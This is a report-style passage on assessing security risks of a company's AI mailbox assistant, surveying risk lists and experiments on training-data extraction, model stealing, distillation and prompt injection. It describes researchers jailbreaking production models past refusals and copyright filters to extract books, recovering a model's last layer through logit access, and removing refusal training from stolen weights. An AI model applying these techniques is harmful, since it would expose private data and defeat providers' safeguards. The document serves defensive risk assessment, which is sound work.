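Excessive agency means that an application has more functions, permissions or freedom to act than its job requires, so a mistaken or manipulated output can do damage. Vector and embedding weaknesses are flaws in the databases that retrieve documents by similarity of meaning. Improper output handling occurs when other software accepts a model's output without checking it. Unbounded consumption means that the application doesn't adequately limit use. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* lists the possible results as disrupted service, ruinous bills and cloning of the model. The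 name makes this last risk hard to find, because few people looking for model theft would think to search for "consumption".

A model can produce falsehoods without being attacked or asked to, so misinformation would be a safety risk under the criteria that Lin and colleagues and Qi and colleagues propose. Yet it is seventh on OWASP's security list. OWASP evidently gives more weight to what goes wrong in applications than to which discipline a problem belongs to, and that is the better approach for a risk register.

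OWASP (2025) published a separate list for agents in December 2025. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises the first entry, *agent goal hijack*, as malicious content changing an agent's objective or its path to a decision. The next three are the misuse of legitimate tools, the abuse of an agent's inherited identities and privileges, and compromised components from suppliers. The remaining six are unexpected code execution, poisoned memory, insecure communication between agents, failures that cascade between agents, people's misplaced trust in agents, and rogue agents. The company's mailbox assistant is an agent, so this list fits it more closely than the general one. A company that used the same model only to summarise product reviews could skip much of it.

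MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of the ways attackers target AI systems. ATLAS distinguishes tactics, the attacker's aims at each stage of an attack, from techniques, the means of achieving them. In September 2025 it had 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies, according to a copy of MITRE's *Updates* (2025). By August 2026, EC-Council, which trains security professionals, put the totals at 16 tactics, 170 techniques and 57 case studies. The 170 probably includes sub-techniques, in which case the comparable figure for September 2025 is 112.

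In the September 2025 edition, MITRE began grading each technique by the evidence for it, a practice that other compilers would do well to adopt. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise against a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in an actual incident. An assessor can copy the grade into the register beside the entry, so that readers know whether the entry rests on a laboratory result or a real attack. MITRE (2026) has also begun to develop code for rehearsing attacks, including prompt injection against organisations' chatbots.

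The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a set of voluntary commitments that model providers can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter, which applies only to providers of the most capable models, requires signatories to assess four risks to society: loss of control over the model, harmful manipulation, "cyber offence" (using a model to attack computer systems), and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories must also protect unreleased model weights from theft by insiders or outsiders. "Security" in the chapter's title therefore means protecting the model, while attacks carried out with the model count as safety risks. The example company has no duties under this chapter, but it can ask whether its provider has signed.

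| List | Security matters it covers | Notable gaps |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's Profile (2024) | Attacks with AI and on AI; leaks, jailbreaks and suppliers under other headings | No separate entry for agents with excessive powers; nothing that lacked evidence by mid-2024 |
| Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy (2025) | Attacks on AI systems, by the attacker's goal | Failures without an attacker; no line for model extraction in the generative index |
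| OWASP's list for language model applications (2026) | Ten ranked weaknesses and failures, some without an attacker | Criminals' use of their own models; no separate entry for model cloning |
| OWASP's list for agents (2025) | Hijacked goals, misused tools, stolen privileges, failures among agents | No separate entries for memorised training data or copied models |
| MITRE's ATLAS | Attackers' techniques, graded by evidence | Accidents; any ranking by likelihood or damage |
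| EU code, Safety and Security chapter (2025) | Cyber offence; theft of model weights | The deploying company's own assets, such as customer records |

No single list would be enough for the company. The list for agents and the Profile's twelve definitions would together cover most of what it needs, and ATLAS would help it work out how a particular attack might proceed.

### When experts and incident records disagree

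Earlier editions of OWASP's list relied on practitioners' judgement, but the compilers of the 2026 edition also checked that judgement against records of incidents. According to ReversingLabs, a software security company, the project collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, then used automatic classifiers to sort them by type. Of these, 6,639 (86%) contained enough detail to be sorted. According to Invicti, another security company, the practitioners' vote counted for three quarters of the final ranking and the incident data for one quarter.

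The two agreed on some risks. Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity, quoted in OWASP's announcement, says the agreement is clearest for excessive agency, which rose from sixth place to third. Infosecurity Magazine reports that they also closely matched on the disclosure of sensitive information.

The main exception is prompt injection, which practitioners rank first even though it would not have made the top ten on raw incident counts. OWASP's explanation is that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This is plausible, and if it is right, the low count is no reason to relax those defences. But the count would also be low if attackers seldom tried injection, if victims seldom noticed it, or if people reporting a data leak never found out that an injected instruction had caused it. The counts alone cannot show which explanation is right. Testing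 OWASP's explanation would require comparing organisations that defend against injection with similar ones that do not.

Vulnerability databases mostly contain flaws that researchers found in products, whether or not a criminal ever exploited them. A company that discovers a leak in an application built for its own use has little reason to report it there. Companies that sell AI security products sponsor the project, and many of the practitioners who vote presumably work in that trade, so they are well placed to know about these risks but also have some reason to rate them highly.

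The disagreement matters less for identifying risks than for estimating how often they will occur. The example company should list prompt injection whichever side is right, because its assistant reads mail from strangers and can look up customer records. The company then has to estimate how often such an attack will occur, and a rank on OWASP's list is a poor substitute for that estimate.

### What a count of documents measures

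An assessor can consult a collection of risk lists instead of reading them one at a time. The largest collection used in this report is the MIT AI Risk Repository, which extracts each risk from existing frameworks found by searching the literature and asking experts. It classifies the risks by cause and by subject. The causal classification records whether a person or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. The subject classification assigns each risk to one of seven domains, which are divided into 24 subdomains.

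The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (December 2025) describes a database of over 1,600 risks from 65 frameworks, but the project's website gives over 1,700 from 74. The smaller figures seem to be left over from the previous edition, because the update's version history adds up to 74 frameworks (43 + 13 + 9 + 9).

In the 2024 edition of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which covers risk frameworks, 68% of the documents covered the domain of privacy and security. In a related project, the repository's team had a language model rate about 1,000 governance documents, such as laws, bills and policies. These came from AGORA, a collection that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology maintains. "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks" was among the five most covered subdomains, along with governance failure, lack of capability or robustness, loss of privacy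 and lack of transparency. Risks from interactions between several AI systems were among the five least covered.

These figures measure how much attention security risks receive, which is little guide to how likely those risks are. A document counts towards the 68% whether it devotes a chapter to security or a sentence. Compilers also read one another, so ten frameworks that mention model theft may all have taken the idea from a single earlier one. The count of risks also depends on how finely each author divides the subject. NIST's security entry contains two nearly opposite risks under one heading, while its attack taxonomy lists prompt injection four times. Counting the risks in each document could therefore give quite different totals, even if neither contains more danger.

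Two of the nine frameworks added in December 2025 are based on real events. One classifies 499 publicly reported failures of generative AI, and the other draws on 135 incidents with chatbots. But a count of frameworks gives each the same weight as a paper based entirely on theory.

The governance figures need further caution. Most documents in AGORA are English-language proposals at the US federal level, so they reflect what US lawmakers and officials discuss. The MIT team also found that the language model tended to mark a document as covering a risk whenever it contained common governance terms. "Security" is a common word in such texts, so this error may inflate the figure for the security subdomain, although the team does not report by how much.

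An assessor can still use high counts to check a company's risk register. If most frameworks include a risk that the register omits, the company should be able to explain why. But a low count is not a good reason to leave a risk out. Risks from interactions between agents, for example, may be mentioned rarely because agents were uncommon when most of the documents were written, and two of the ten entries in OWASP's list for agents already cover them.

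### How lists age

NIST wrote in its July 2024 Profile that models could reportedly find "some vulnerabilities" in systems and write code to exploit them, which was a fair summary at the time.

On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every completed run. The designers had strengthened the network's defences and had not deliberately planted a way in. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168. Engadget's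 *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed.

Several of the test conditions favoured the attacker. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no person or AI was responding to intrusions, and one set of Windows protections was off for technical reasons. A setup error gave the models access to internal systems from the start, though not login credentials. The network was also small, with no real users and none of the cloud services most organisations now depend on, but it had none of the neglected old software that makes many real networks easier to enter. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the test network may be more secure than many live networks, according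 to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Haigh also warned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or that it could evade a capable security team.

Even with those reservations, "some vulnerabilities" no longer describes what models can do. Most of the change came quickly. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier AISI network from start to finish, though AISI recorded success in only three of the model's ten attempts.

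AISI also tracks progress by the length of the security tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the same tasks take human experts. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models then exceeded the earlier projections. If an organisation reviews its risk register every two years, task length would grow 8-fold between reviews with a doubling time of eight months (2 to the power 24/8), and about 34-fold with a doubling time of 4.7 months (2 to the power 24/4.7).

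NIST identified the right risk in 2024, since half of its security entry covered attacks with AI, but its description of how capable the attackers' tools were went out of date. An organisation that keeps identification separate from estimation can therefore leave such an entry in place and revise only the likelihood. Haigh advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. Help Net Security also quotes Haigh as expecting models that anyone can download to reach comparable ability during 2027. Attackers would then not need access to a provider's service, so the provider's safeguards and monitoring would offer no protection.

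A list can also become outdated because it lacks a whole category of risk. The Profile has no equivalent of OWASP's "excessive agency", a risk that grew as companies gave models tools and permission to use them. Revising the likelihoods of listed risks won't add a missing one, so the company has to check newer lists and re-examine its own system whenever the assistant gains a tool.

### Revisions under way at NIST

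NIST is revising the AI Risk Management Framework, the general document that the Profile adapts to generative AI. The web edition of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) attributes part of the revision to the AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. These instructions reflect a change of government policy rather than new evidence about risks. None of these subjects is itself a security matter, but if NIST later applied the same policy to the Profile and cut the entry on bias and homogenisation, the warning about single points of failure could disappear with it. NIST also announced on its *AI Risk Management Framework* page in April 2026 that it was planning a profile for operators of critical infrastructure.

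The cybersecurity profile for AI, NIST IR 8596, is further along. NIST has renamed it from Cyber AI Profile to Cyber SI Profile, with SI standing for "Super Intelligence", so anyone searching for it may need both names. The profile treats the protection of AI systems, attacks that use AI and defence that uses AI as separate topics, which should help readers who found the two halves of the 2024 entry confusing. At a workshop on the draft in January 2026, participants asked for a consistent taxonomy and discussed how stable the profile would remain over time (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026, *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*). NIST held three more working sessions in April and May, and was still reviewing comments in mid-November 2026. The December 2025 draft falls just on the wrong side of the NCSC's line.

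## Experiments that extract training data and copy models

Much of the evidence that attackers can extract memorised data or copy a model comes from laboratory experiments. These can show that an attack works, under which conditions and at what price. They are much weaker evidence of how often anyone will try it, because the experimenters choose a convenient target, often know what they are looking for and sometimes have the owner's permission.

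### Memorisation, extraction and membership

A model has memorised a passage if its weights encode that passage in some form, and an attacker extracts the passage by getting the model to output it. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) distinguish extractable from discoverable memorisation. A passage is extractably memorised if somebody without access to the training data can construct a prompt that makes the model produce it word for word. It is discoverably memorised if the model completes it when given its true beginning. Discoverable memorisation is easier to measure, but the tester must already have the text.

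Membership inference is a narrower attack that tests whether a particular text was in the training data. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the least revealing kind of privacy attack, but it can still do harm. If the company with the mailbox fine-tuned a model only on customers' letters about injuries, anyone who established that a person's letter was in the set would learn that this person had reported an injury. *PriMod4AI* (Savaliya, Aufschläger and colleagues, 2026) points out that LINDDUN, an established method for finding privacy threats in software, does not cover membership inference, so assessors can easily overlook it.

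Language models memorise text because of how developers train them. Training adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model that could recite the whole text would score perfectly, and the procedure is the same for phone numbers as for rules of grammar. Each repetition of a passage shifts the weights again, and a larger model has more weights in which to store the passage.

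Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, measured both effects on the GPT-Neo models, which have between 125 million and 6 billion weights and a public training set. They prompted each model with the beginning of a training passage and checked whether it produced the next 50 tokens exactly. A tenfold increase in model size raised the success rate by 19 percentage points. To test whether better guessing could explain this increase, the team gave the same prompts to GPT-2, an OpenAI model with different training data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, against 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. The models rarely reproduced passages that occurred only a few times in the training data, but the success rate rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of copies. Longer prompts also raised the largest model's success rate, from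 33% with 50 tokens of context to 65% with 450.

The team deliberately chose many passages with numerous copies, so these percentages are not leak rates for ordinary training data. The trends are more useful to an assessor than the percentages themselves. Business correspondence is repetitive, and each reply in an e-mail thread usually quotes the earlier messages, so a phone number that a customer typed once may appear twenty times in the company's fine-tuning data.

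### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

In 2020 many people believed that large models would leak little, because they performed almost as well on new text as on their training data. Carlini, Tramèr and their co-authors tested this on the largest GPT-2 model, which had 1.5 billion weights and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text from the web. They had the model generate a large amount of text and ranked the results by signs that they came from the training data, such as an unusually high probability compared with the one another model gave the same text. They took 100 candidates from each of 18 combinations of generating and ranking methods. More than 600 of these 1,800 candidates were verbatim training data, which OpenAI helped to confirm. For the best combination, the share was 67%. One output contained a person's name, postal address, e-mail address, phone number and fax number.

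The experimenters did not search for anyone in particular, so their success rate is weak evidence of how likely a stranger is to extract a specific customer's letter. They chose a model trained on public pages to limit the harm. But the person in that output had published those details as the contact for a software project, and anyone could get them from the model for any purpose. Memorised text can also appear without an attack. Carlini and colleagues found at least one memorised passage among 1,000 sample texts that OpenAI had published to present GPT-3.

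Nasr and colleagues repeated the work on a much larger scale. They generated a billion tokens from each of nine open models and automatically searched the training data for matches of at least 50 tokens. Each model yielded between about 365,000 and 2.9 million different memorised sequences. The same kind of prompts extracted far less from ChatGPT, where only 0.02% of the output consisted of copied passages. The team then found an unusual kind of request that made ChatGPT drop its conversational style and emit training data about 150 times as often. For $200, they recovered more than 10,000 different training passages, the longest over 4,000 characters.

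OpenAI had not published ChatGPT's training data, so the team compared the output with nine terabytes of text from the web. This automatic comparison found matches for 70 of 494 outputs, while the team found 150 by searching the web by hand. They also checked 15,000 outputs for personal information and found memorised details in 16.9%.

The attack worked on one model, and the team gave OpenAI 90 days to deal with it before publishing, so its price and yield are out of date. The contrast between the two rates will stay useful to assessors for longer. A model can almost never recite its training data in ordinary use and still do so readily when someone finds the right trigger. This is the difference between expected and worst-case loss that Qi and colleagues describe.

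### Whole books from open and production models

Averages can hide a second kind of extreme, where a model has memorised little of its training data overall but nearly all of one document. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 200 books on 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens:

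*p* = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*₅₀

Even if the model gave each of the 50 tokens a 90% chance, *p* would be only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The team counted a passage as extracted if *p* was at least 0.1%, or about once in a thousand attempts.

By this measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from a collection of nearly 200,000 books. It had memorised almost all of *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* novel, but less than 0.4% of the novel *Sandman Slim* at the reported thresholds. The chance of an exact continuation was at least one in two for 43% of the *Harry Potter* book, and the team regenerated that book almost perfectly from its first few words. A provider could therefore truthfully report that its model memorised under 1% of its training data even if the model had memorised some documents almost entirely.

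Anyone who downloads a model can read its probabilities and control how it generates text. Users of a production model usually get only its answers, after training and filters have tried to prevent recitation. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four such models in August and September 2025. They supplied a short opening from a book and, if the model continued it closely enough, kept asking for more. Two models complied without a jailbreak. For the other two, the team used an automated method that varies the wording of a request at random until one version gets through. The results for the first *Harry Potter* novel were:

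| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Share of book recovered | Longest passage, in words | Cost of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |

The shares are conservative because the team counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words in the right order. They can't be used to rank the models by risk, since the settings differed between models and each row describes a single run, usually the best one. GPT-4.1's figure is low because the model refused to continue after the first chapter, and it may have memorised more.

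Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract thirteen books, and most experiments recovered no more than 10% of the text. They mostly chose books that an open model was known to have memorised, so even this rate is probably higher than it would be for an average book. As a check, they tried a novel published after all four models had finished training, and the procedure failed at the first step, as it should. They told the providers in September 2025 and waited 90 days, after which the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

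For the company with the mailbox, the nearest equivalent to a famous novel is a text that recurs throughout its correspondence, such as a standard contract. A single customer's letter is a much less promising target, because few copies exist and a stranger who does not know its opening words cannot use them as a prompt. Still, the experiments show that refusals and filters in a commercial product are not a good reason to leave memorised data off the register.

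### What counts as memorised, and what an attacker could obtain

A language model can produce a common phrase without having memorised any particular document, so researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words, before they attribute it to memorisation. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which the open model OLMo 2 32B was prompted with passages from Wikipedia entries in its training data, and with similar passages from entries written later. The model produced the next ten tokens correctly for 7.54% of the training passages and for 1.84% of the later passages, which it could not have seen. By this estimate, about a quarter of the apparent extraction was prediction (1.84 ÷ 7.54 = 24%). For 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

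A dispute about fine-tuning involves the same problem. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu and Mireshghallah (2026) trained three commercial-grade models to expand plot summaries into full text and report that the models then reproduced up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books. Cooper (2026), who took part in several of the book experiments, objects in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that this figure counts matches of only five words, pooled from 100 attempts at every excerpt. The prompts were also detailed summaries of the passages to be reproduced, so a model could match five of the author's words by rearranging the prompt. For 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the reported coverage was between 20% and 51%, although no single output matched its excerpt for more than 20 words.

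The missing experiment is to run the same procedure on books published after the models' training and see how much "coverage" it finds. Without that, the 85–90% figure should not go into a risk assessment. Cooper accepts the longest matches, which run to about 460 words, as genuine extraction, and agrees that fine-tuning can bring out text a model memorised earlier, as previous experiments on ChatGPT with newspaper articles had shown. A company that fine-tunes a provider's model may therefore weaken the provider's protection against recitation.

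Memorised text may still be out of an attacker's reach. If a passage has probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of producing a passage, an attacker needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of extracting it. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B gave some book passages probabilities near 10⁻²¹, which is still higher than it gave any comparable passage from books it had not seen. These passages are memorised, but at a thousand queries a second an attacker would need nearly seven times the age of the universe for the same 95% chance of extracting one. For *The Da Vinci Code*, the team found evidence that the model had memorised 68.5% of the text, but 100,000 attempts per passage would recover only 12.3% of it word for word. They propose using the term "extractable memorisation" only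 when a realistic number of queries would produce the text.

This is a better basis for estimating likelihood than a count of memorised passages, though it still assumes that the attacker has the right prompt. The 50-token rule suits novels better than personal data. A phone number is far shorter than 50 tokens, but its digits are close to random, so a model is unlikely to guess them all. An assessor who applied the rule strictly would dismiss the leaks that customers mind most.

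### Deduplication, differential privacy and output filters

Since repetition increases memorisation, developers can remove duplicate passages before training. Experiments by Carlini and colleagues in 2022 suggest that this should help, but the models also memorised some passages that had only a few copies. GPT-2 leaked training data even though OpenAI had removed duplicate documents. Nasr and colleagues tested two sizes of the open model Pythia, each trained with and without deduplication, and the deduplicated versions emitted slightly more memorised text (0.578% of tokens against 0.453% for the smaller size). This may be because the dataset was smaller, so training passed over the remaining text more often. Deduplication takes little effort and is sensible for the company's letters, particularly for quoted threads, but it does not guarantee that a model won't leak them.

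Differential privacy does provide a guarantee. Let *M* be a training procedure that includes some randomness, and let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ in a single record. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible trained models,

P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · P[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. Developers usually achieve this by limiting how much each record can change the weights and then adding random noise. The bound also applies to everything the model later generates, as long as the model has no other access to the record.

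The formula directly limits membership inference. Suppose δ is zero and an attacker is willing to be wrong about 1% of the people whose letters were not in the data. With ε = 1, the attacker can correctly identify at most 2.7% of the people whose letters were in the data. With ε = 5, the same calculation gives 148%, so the bound hardly restricts the attacker. A supplier's statement that its model is "differentially private" therefore means little without the value of ε.

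The definition of a record matters just as much. If the company treats each letter as a separate record and a customer's phone number occurs in ten of them, the factor for that number becomes e^(10ε), or about 22,000 with ε = 1. Carlini and colleagues therefore describe differential privacy as ineffective against memorisation of highly duplicated data. The company could treat all of a customer's letters as one record, but this would require more noise. Noise mainly hurts a model's performance on rare cases, and private training also takes longer. Carlini and colleagues note that, as of 2020, the developers of GPT-2, GPT-3 and Google's T5 had all trained their models without differential privacy. The guarantee also does not cover the customer records that the assistant looks up while running.

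Output filters are meant to stop memorised text before it reaches the user. In the experiments on production models, Gemini's interface at first cut off its response with a notice about reciting copyrighted material, and Claude refused when the requested passages were too long. Ahmed and colleagues got around both obstacles by adjusting their requests. GPT-4.1 refused more persistently, but the same request sometimes succeeded after a delay. These safeguards make deliberate extraction harder and probably prevent most accidental recitation. But a filter that compares output with known books will not detect a private letter unless someone has added that letter to the texts it checks against.

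### Three ways to copy a model

An intruder who breaks into the provider's computers and steals the weights has the complete model. Experiments on querying models don't measure this risk, which depends on the provider's general security and the attackers' skill. AISI's tests of whether models can break into simulated networks are more relevant. Someone who can only send queries may instead calculate some of the weights or train another model to imitate the answers.

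Recovery by calculation began with much simpler models. Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2016 that a customer of an online prediction service could reconstruct certain models from their answers. One type, logistic regression, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results together with a constant and converts the sum into a probability *P*. An attacker who sees *P* can reverse the last step:

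log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*

Because the attacker chose the inputs *x*, each query gives a linear equation with *n* + 1 unknowns. If a model has 20 inputs, the attacker can work out all 21 unknowns from 21 suitable queries.

No such short cut exists for copying all the weights of a large language model. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) lists some of the reasons. Earlier methods needed far smaller models, simpler internal functions, more precise outputs, and inputs that the attacker could change by tiny amounts. However, the paper shows that an attacker can still extract the last layer.

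### How output scores reveal a model's width

Before choosing a token, a language model condenses the text so far into a list of *h* numbers. This *h* is the model's hidden width, which many developers keep secret because it tends to indicate the size of the whole model. The last layer multiplies the list by a matrix *W* to produce a score for each of the *l* tokens in the vocabulary:

*y* = *W* · *g*(prompt)

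Here *g*(prompt) has *h* entries and *y* has *l* entries. The vocabulary size *l* is much larger than the hidden width *h*. In the smallest of Meta's first Llama models, *h* is 4,096 and *l* is 32,000.

A toy model with three tokens and a hidden width of two shows how outputs can reveal a model's hidden width. Suppose the last layer turns the hidden numbers *a* and *b* into the scores (*a*, *b*, *a* + *b*). Three prompts might produce (2, 1, 3), (1, 4, 5) and (3, 5, 8). The third output is the sum of the first two, and any further output will also be a combination of them. All possible outputs therefore lie on a plane, so an observer who sees only the outputs can tell that the model works with two hidden numbers.

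The same holds for a real model. If the scores from *n* prompts form the columns of a matrix *Q*, then *Q* = *W* · *H*, where the columns of *H* are the hidden lists. The rank of *Q* (the number of its independent columns) cannot exceed *h*, and once *n* is larger than *h*, it almost always equals *h*. Rounding errors obscure the rank, so Carlini and colleagues looked for a sudden drop in the singular values, which measure how far the outputs spread in each independent direction. For an open Pythia model with a width of 2,048, they estimated 2,047. For the smallest GPT-2, they estimated 757 instead of 768, and on inspection found that the model effectively used only 757 dimensions.

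The attacker can also recover *W*, but only up to multiplication by an unknown *h* × *h* matrix *G*. Replacing *W* with *W* · *G* and the hidden list *g* with *G*⁻¹ · *g* leaves every score unchanged, so the attacker cannot determine *G* from the scores. For the small Llama model, *W* would have 4,096 × 32,000 = 131 million entries, about 2% of the model's 7 billion weights, which is not enough to run the model.

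OpenAI's interface showed the probabilities of only the most likely tokens, but it also let users raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. The team could work out the remaining scores by combining the two functions. They recovered the last layers of the older OpenAI models ada and babbage for under $20 and confirmed their widths as 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of a GPT-3.5 model for about $200 and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost up to $2,000. OpenAI asked them not to publish the width, and they did not try to recover that layer.

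OpenAI had given permission for this work, so the experiment shows that the calculation is correct and cheap but did not test whether a provider would notice an unauthorized user sending millions of queries. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequence of knowing the layer. In a risk register, this result gives good support to an entry about the secrecy of a model's design but very little to one about theft of a working model.

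After the team reported the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in ways that made it impossible or more expensive. The team had suggested, among other measures, forbidding users to adjust scores and read probabilities in the same request, which would make the attack about ten times as costly. Hiding the probabilities alone is not enough, because an attacker who can adjust scores can still reconstruct them from the chosen tokens. By April 2026, according to *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026), OpenAI offered no access to probabilities in GPT-5, while Google's Gemini returned those of the top 20 tokens. Withholding probabilities has a drawback for customers, because outsiders need them to measure how much a model has memorised.

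### Distillation

In distillation, somebody collects prompts, obtains answers from a "teacher" model and trains a "student" on the pairs. If only the text of the answers is available, this is ordinary fine-tuning on text that happens to come from another model. If the teacher's probabilities are available too, the student can learn from every token the teacher considered, by minimising

−Σ *p*(*v*) · log *q*(*v*), summed over all tokens *v*

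where *p* is the teacher's probability for a token and *q* the student's. The sum is smallest when the two agree. A provider that hides probabilities makes distillation less efficient, but it cannot hide the answers it sells.

Two experiments from early 2025 suggest how much training on another model's answers alone can improve a model. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used its reasoning model R1 to help produce about 800,000 examples and fine-tuned smaller open models on them. One of these, with 32 billion weights, solved 72.6% of the problems in a well-known mathematics competition. The same base model reached 47% when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error instead. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model on only 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers from a Google model. After 26 minutes of training on 16 processors, their model's score in the same competition rose from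 8 problems out of 30 to 15.

Neither experiment produced a full copy of the teacher. In Carlini and colleagues' terms, the goal of distillation is accuracy, meaning similar performance on some kind of task, while the goal of recovering weights is fidelity, meaning the same output for every input. A competitor seldom needs fidelity. Both students were already capable models, and answers in mathematics are easy to check. DeepSeek was also distilling its own model, so nobody was trying to stop it. The experiments make it plausible that a customer with a modest budget could copy a narrow skill, but they don't show how often customers try.

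A provider can hinder distillation by watching for suspicious queries, but someone collecting training data may ask much the same questions as an ordinary heavy user. An attacker can also spread the queries over many accounts, and pooling all users' queries to detect this creates a new privacy risk, as the 2024 paper on model stealing notes about its own attack. In 2025, Savani and colleagues tried another defence, antidistillation sampling, which alters the teacher model's choice of tokens so that its reasoning still leads to good answers but makes poor training material. The student models did learn less, though stronger protection also reduced the teacher's accuracy somewhat. The tests used small models, and the students trained on the text exactly as the teacher produced it, whereas a determined copier could rewrite it first.

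### From the owner's loss to other people's

Copying a model first harms the provider that owns it, because a competitor with the weights or a good imitation can offer the same service without paying for the original training. A company that uses the provider's general model loses nothing directly if somebody distils it, but it would if the copied skill came from the company's own fine-tuning.

Other people are at risk when the copy runs without the original's safeguards. Some safeguards, such as input and output filters and account monitoring, are separate programs on the provider's computers, so a thief who takes only the weights does not get them. The weights do include the effects of training the model to refuse dangerous requests, but the thief can undo that training by fine-tuning the model. A distilled student learns to refuse only if its training examples include refusals, and the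 person who selects the examples can leave those out. Partial recovery of a single layer does not create this risk because it does not produce a working model.

Stealing a model also makes it easier to extract the data it has memorised. An attacker who has the weights can read every probability, send unlimited queries and choose the method of generation. Cooper and Lemley's team worked under these conditions when it regenerated a whole novel. If the provider stores a version of the model that the company has fine-tuned on its correspondence, the stolen file may contain customers' letters. The company should record the theft of that version as a risk to its customers, and find out where the provider keeps it and who can copy it.

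## Experiments on prompt injection and jailbreaking

Unlike data extraction and model copying, which take information from a model, prompt injection and jailbreaking change what the model does. The attacker only needs a way to give the model text. Both attacks work because of how a language model receives its instructions.

### Instructions and data in one stream of text

The mailbox assistant's model receives the company's instructions and a stranger's e-mail in one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token from the whole sequence. Developers put markers between the parts and train the model to give the company's instructions priority. But the model has learned this priority from examples, and no part of the program enforces it. An instruction in the e-mail can therefore affect the reply in the same way as an instruction from the company.

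Parameterised queries reliably prevent SQL injection, in which a database executes a command that someone has typed into a form. The program sends the database a command with a blank in it and supplies the user's input separately. Because the database interprets the command before filling in the blank, it treats the input as a value, even if the input looks like a command.

This remedy does not work for language models, as David C argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025. A prompt has no blank reserved for data, because all the text in it helps determine the next token. If a recruiter asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve it, the model cannot reliably treat that instruction as data.

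David C therefore thinks that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites, but only after a decade of breaches, and David C fears a similar wave as companies build generative AI into most of their applications. The prediction is based on how current models work, so a different design could prove it wrong. The experiments so far are consistent with the prediction, because persistent attackers still succeed in some scenarios against even the most resistant models, although success rates have fallen a long way.

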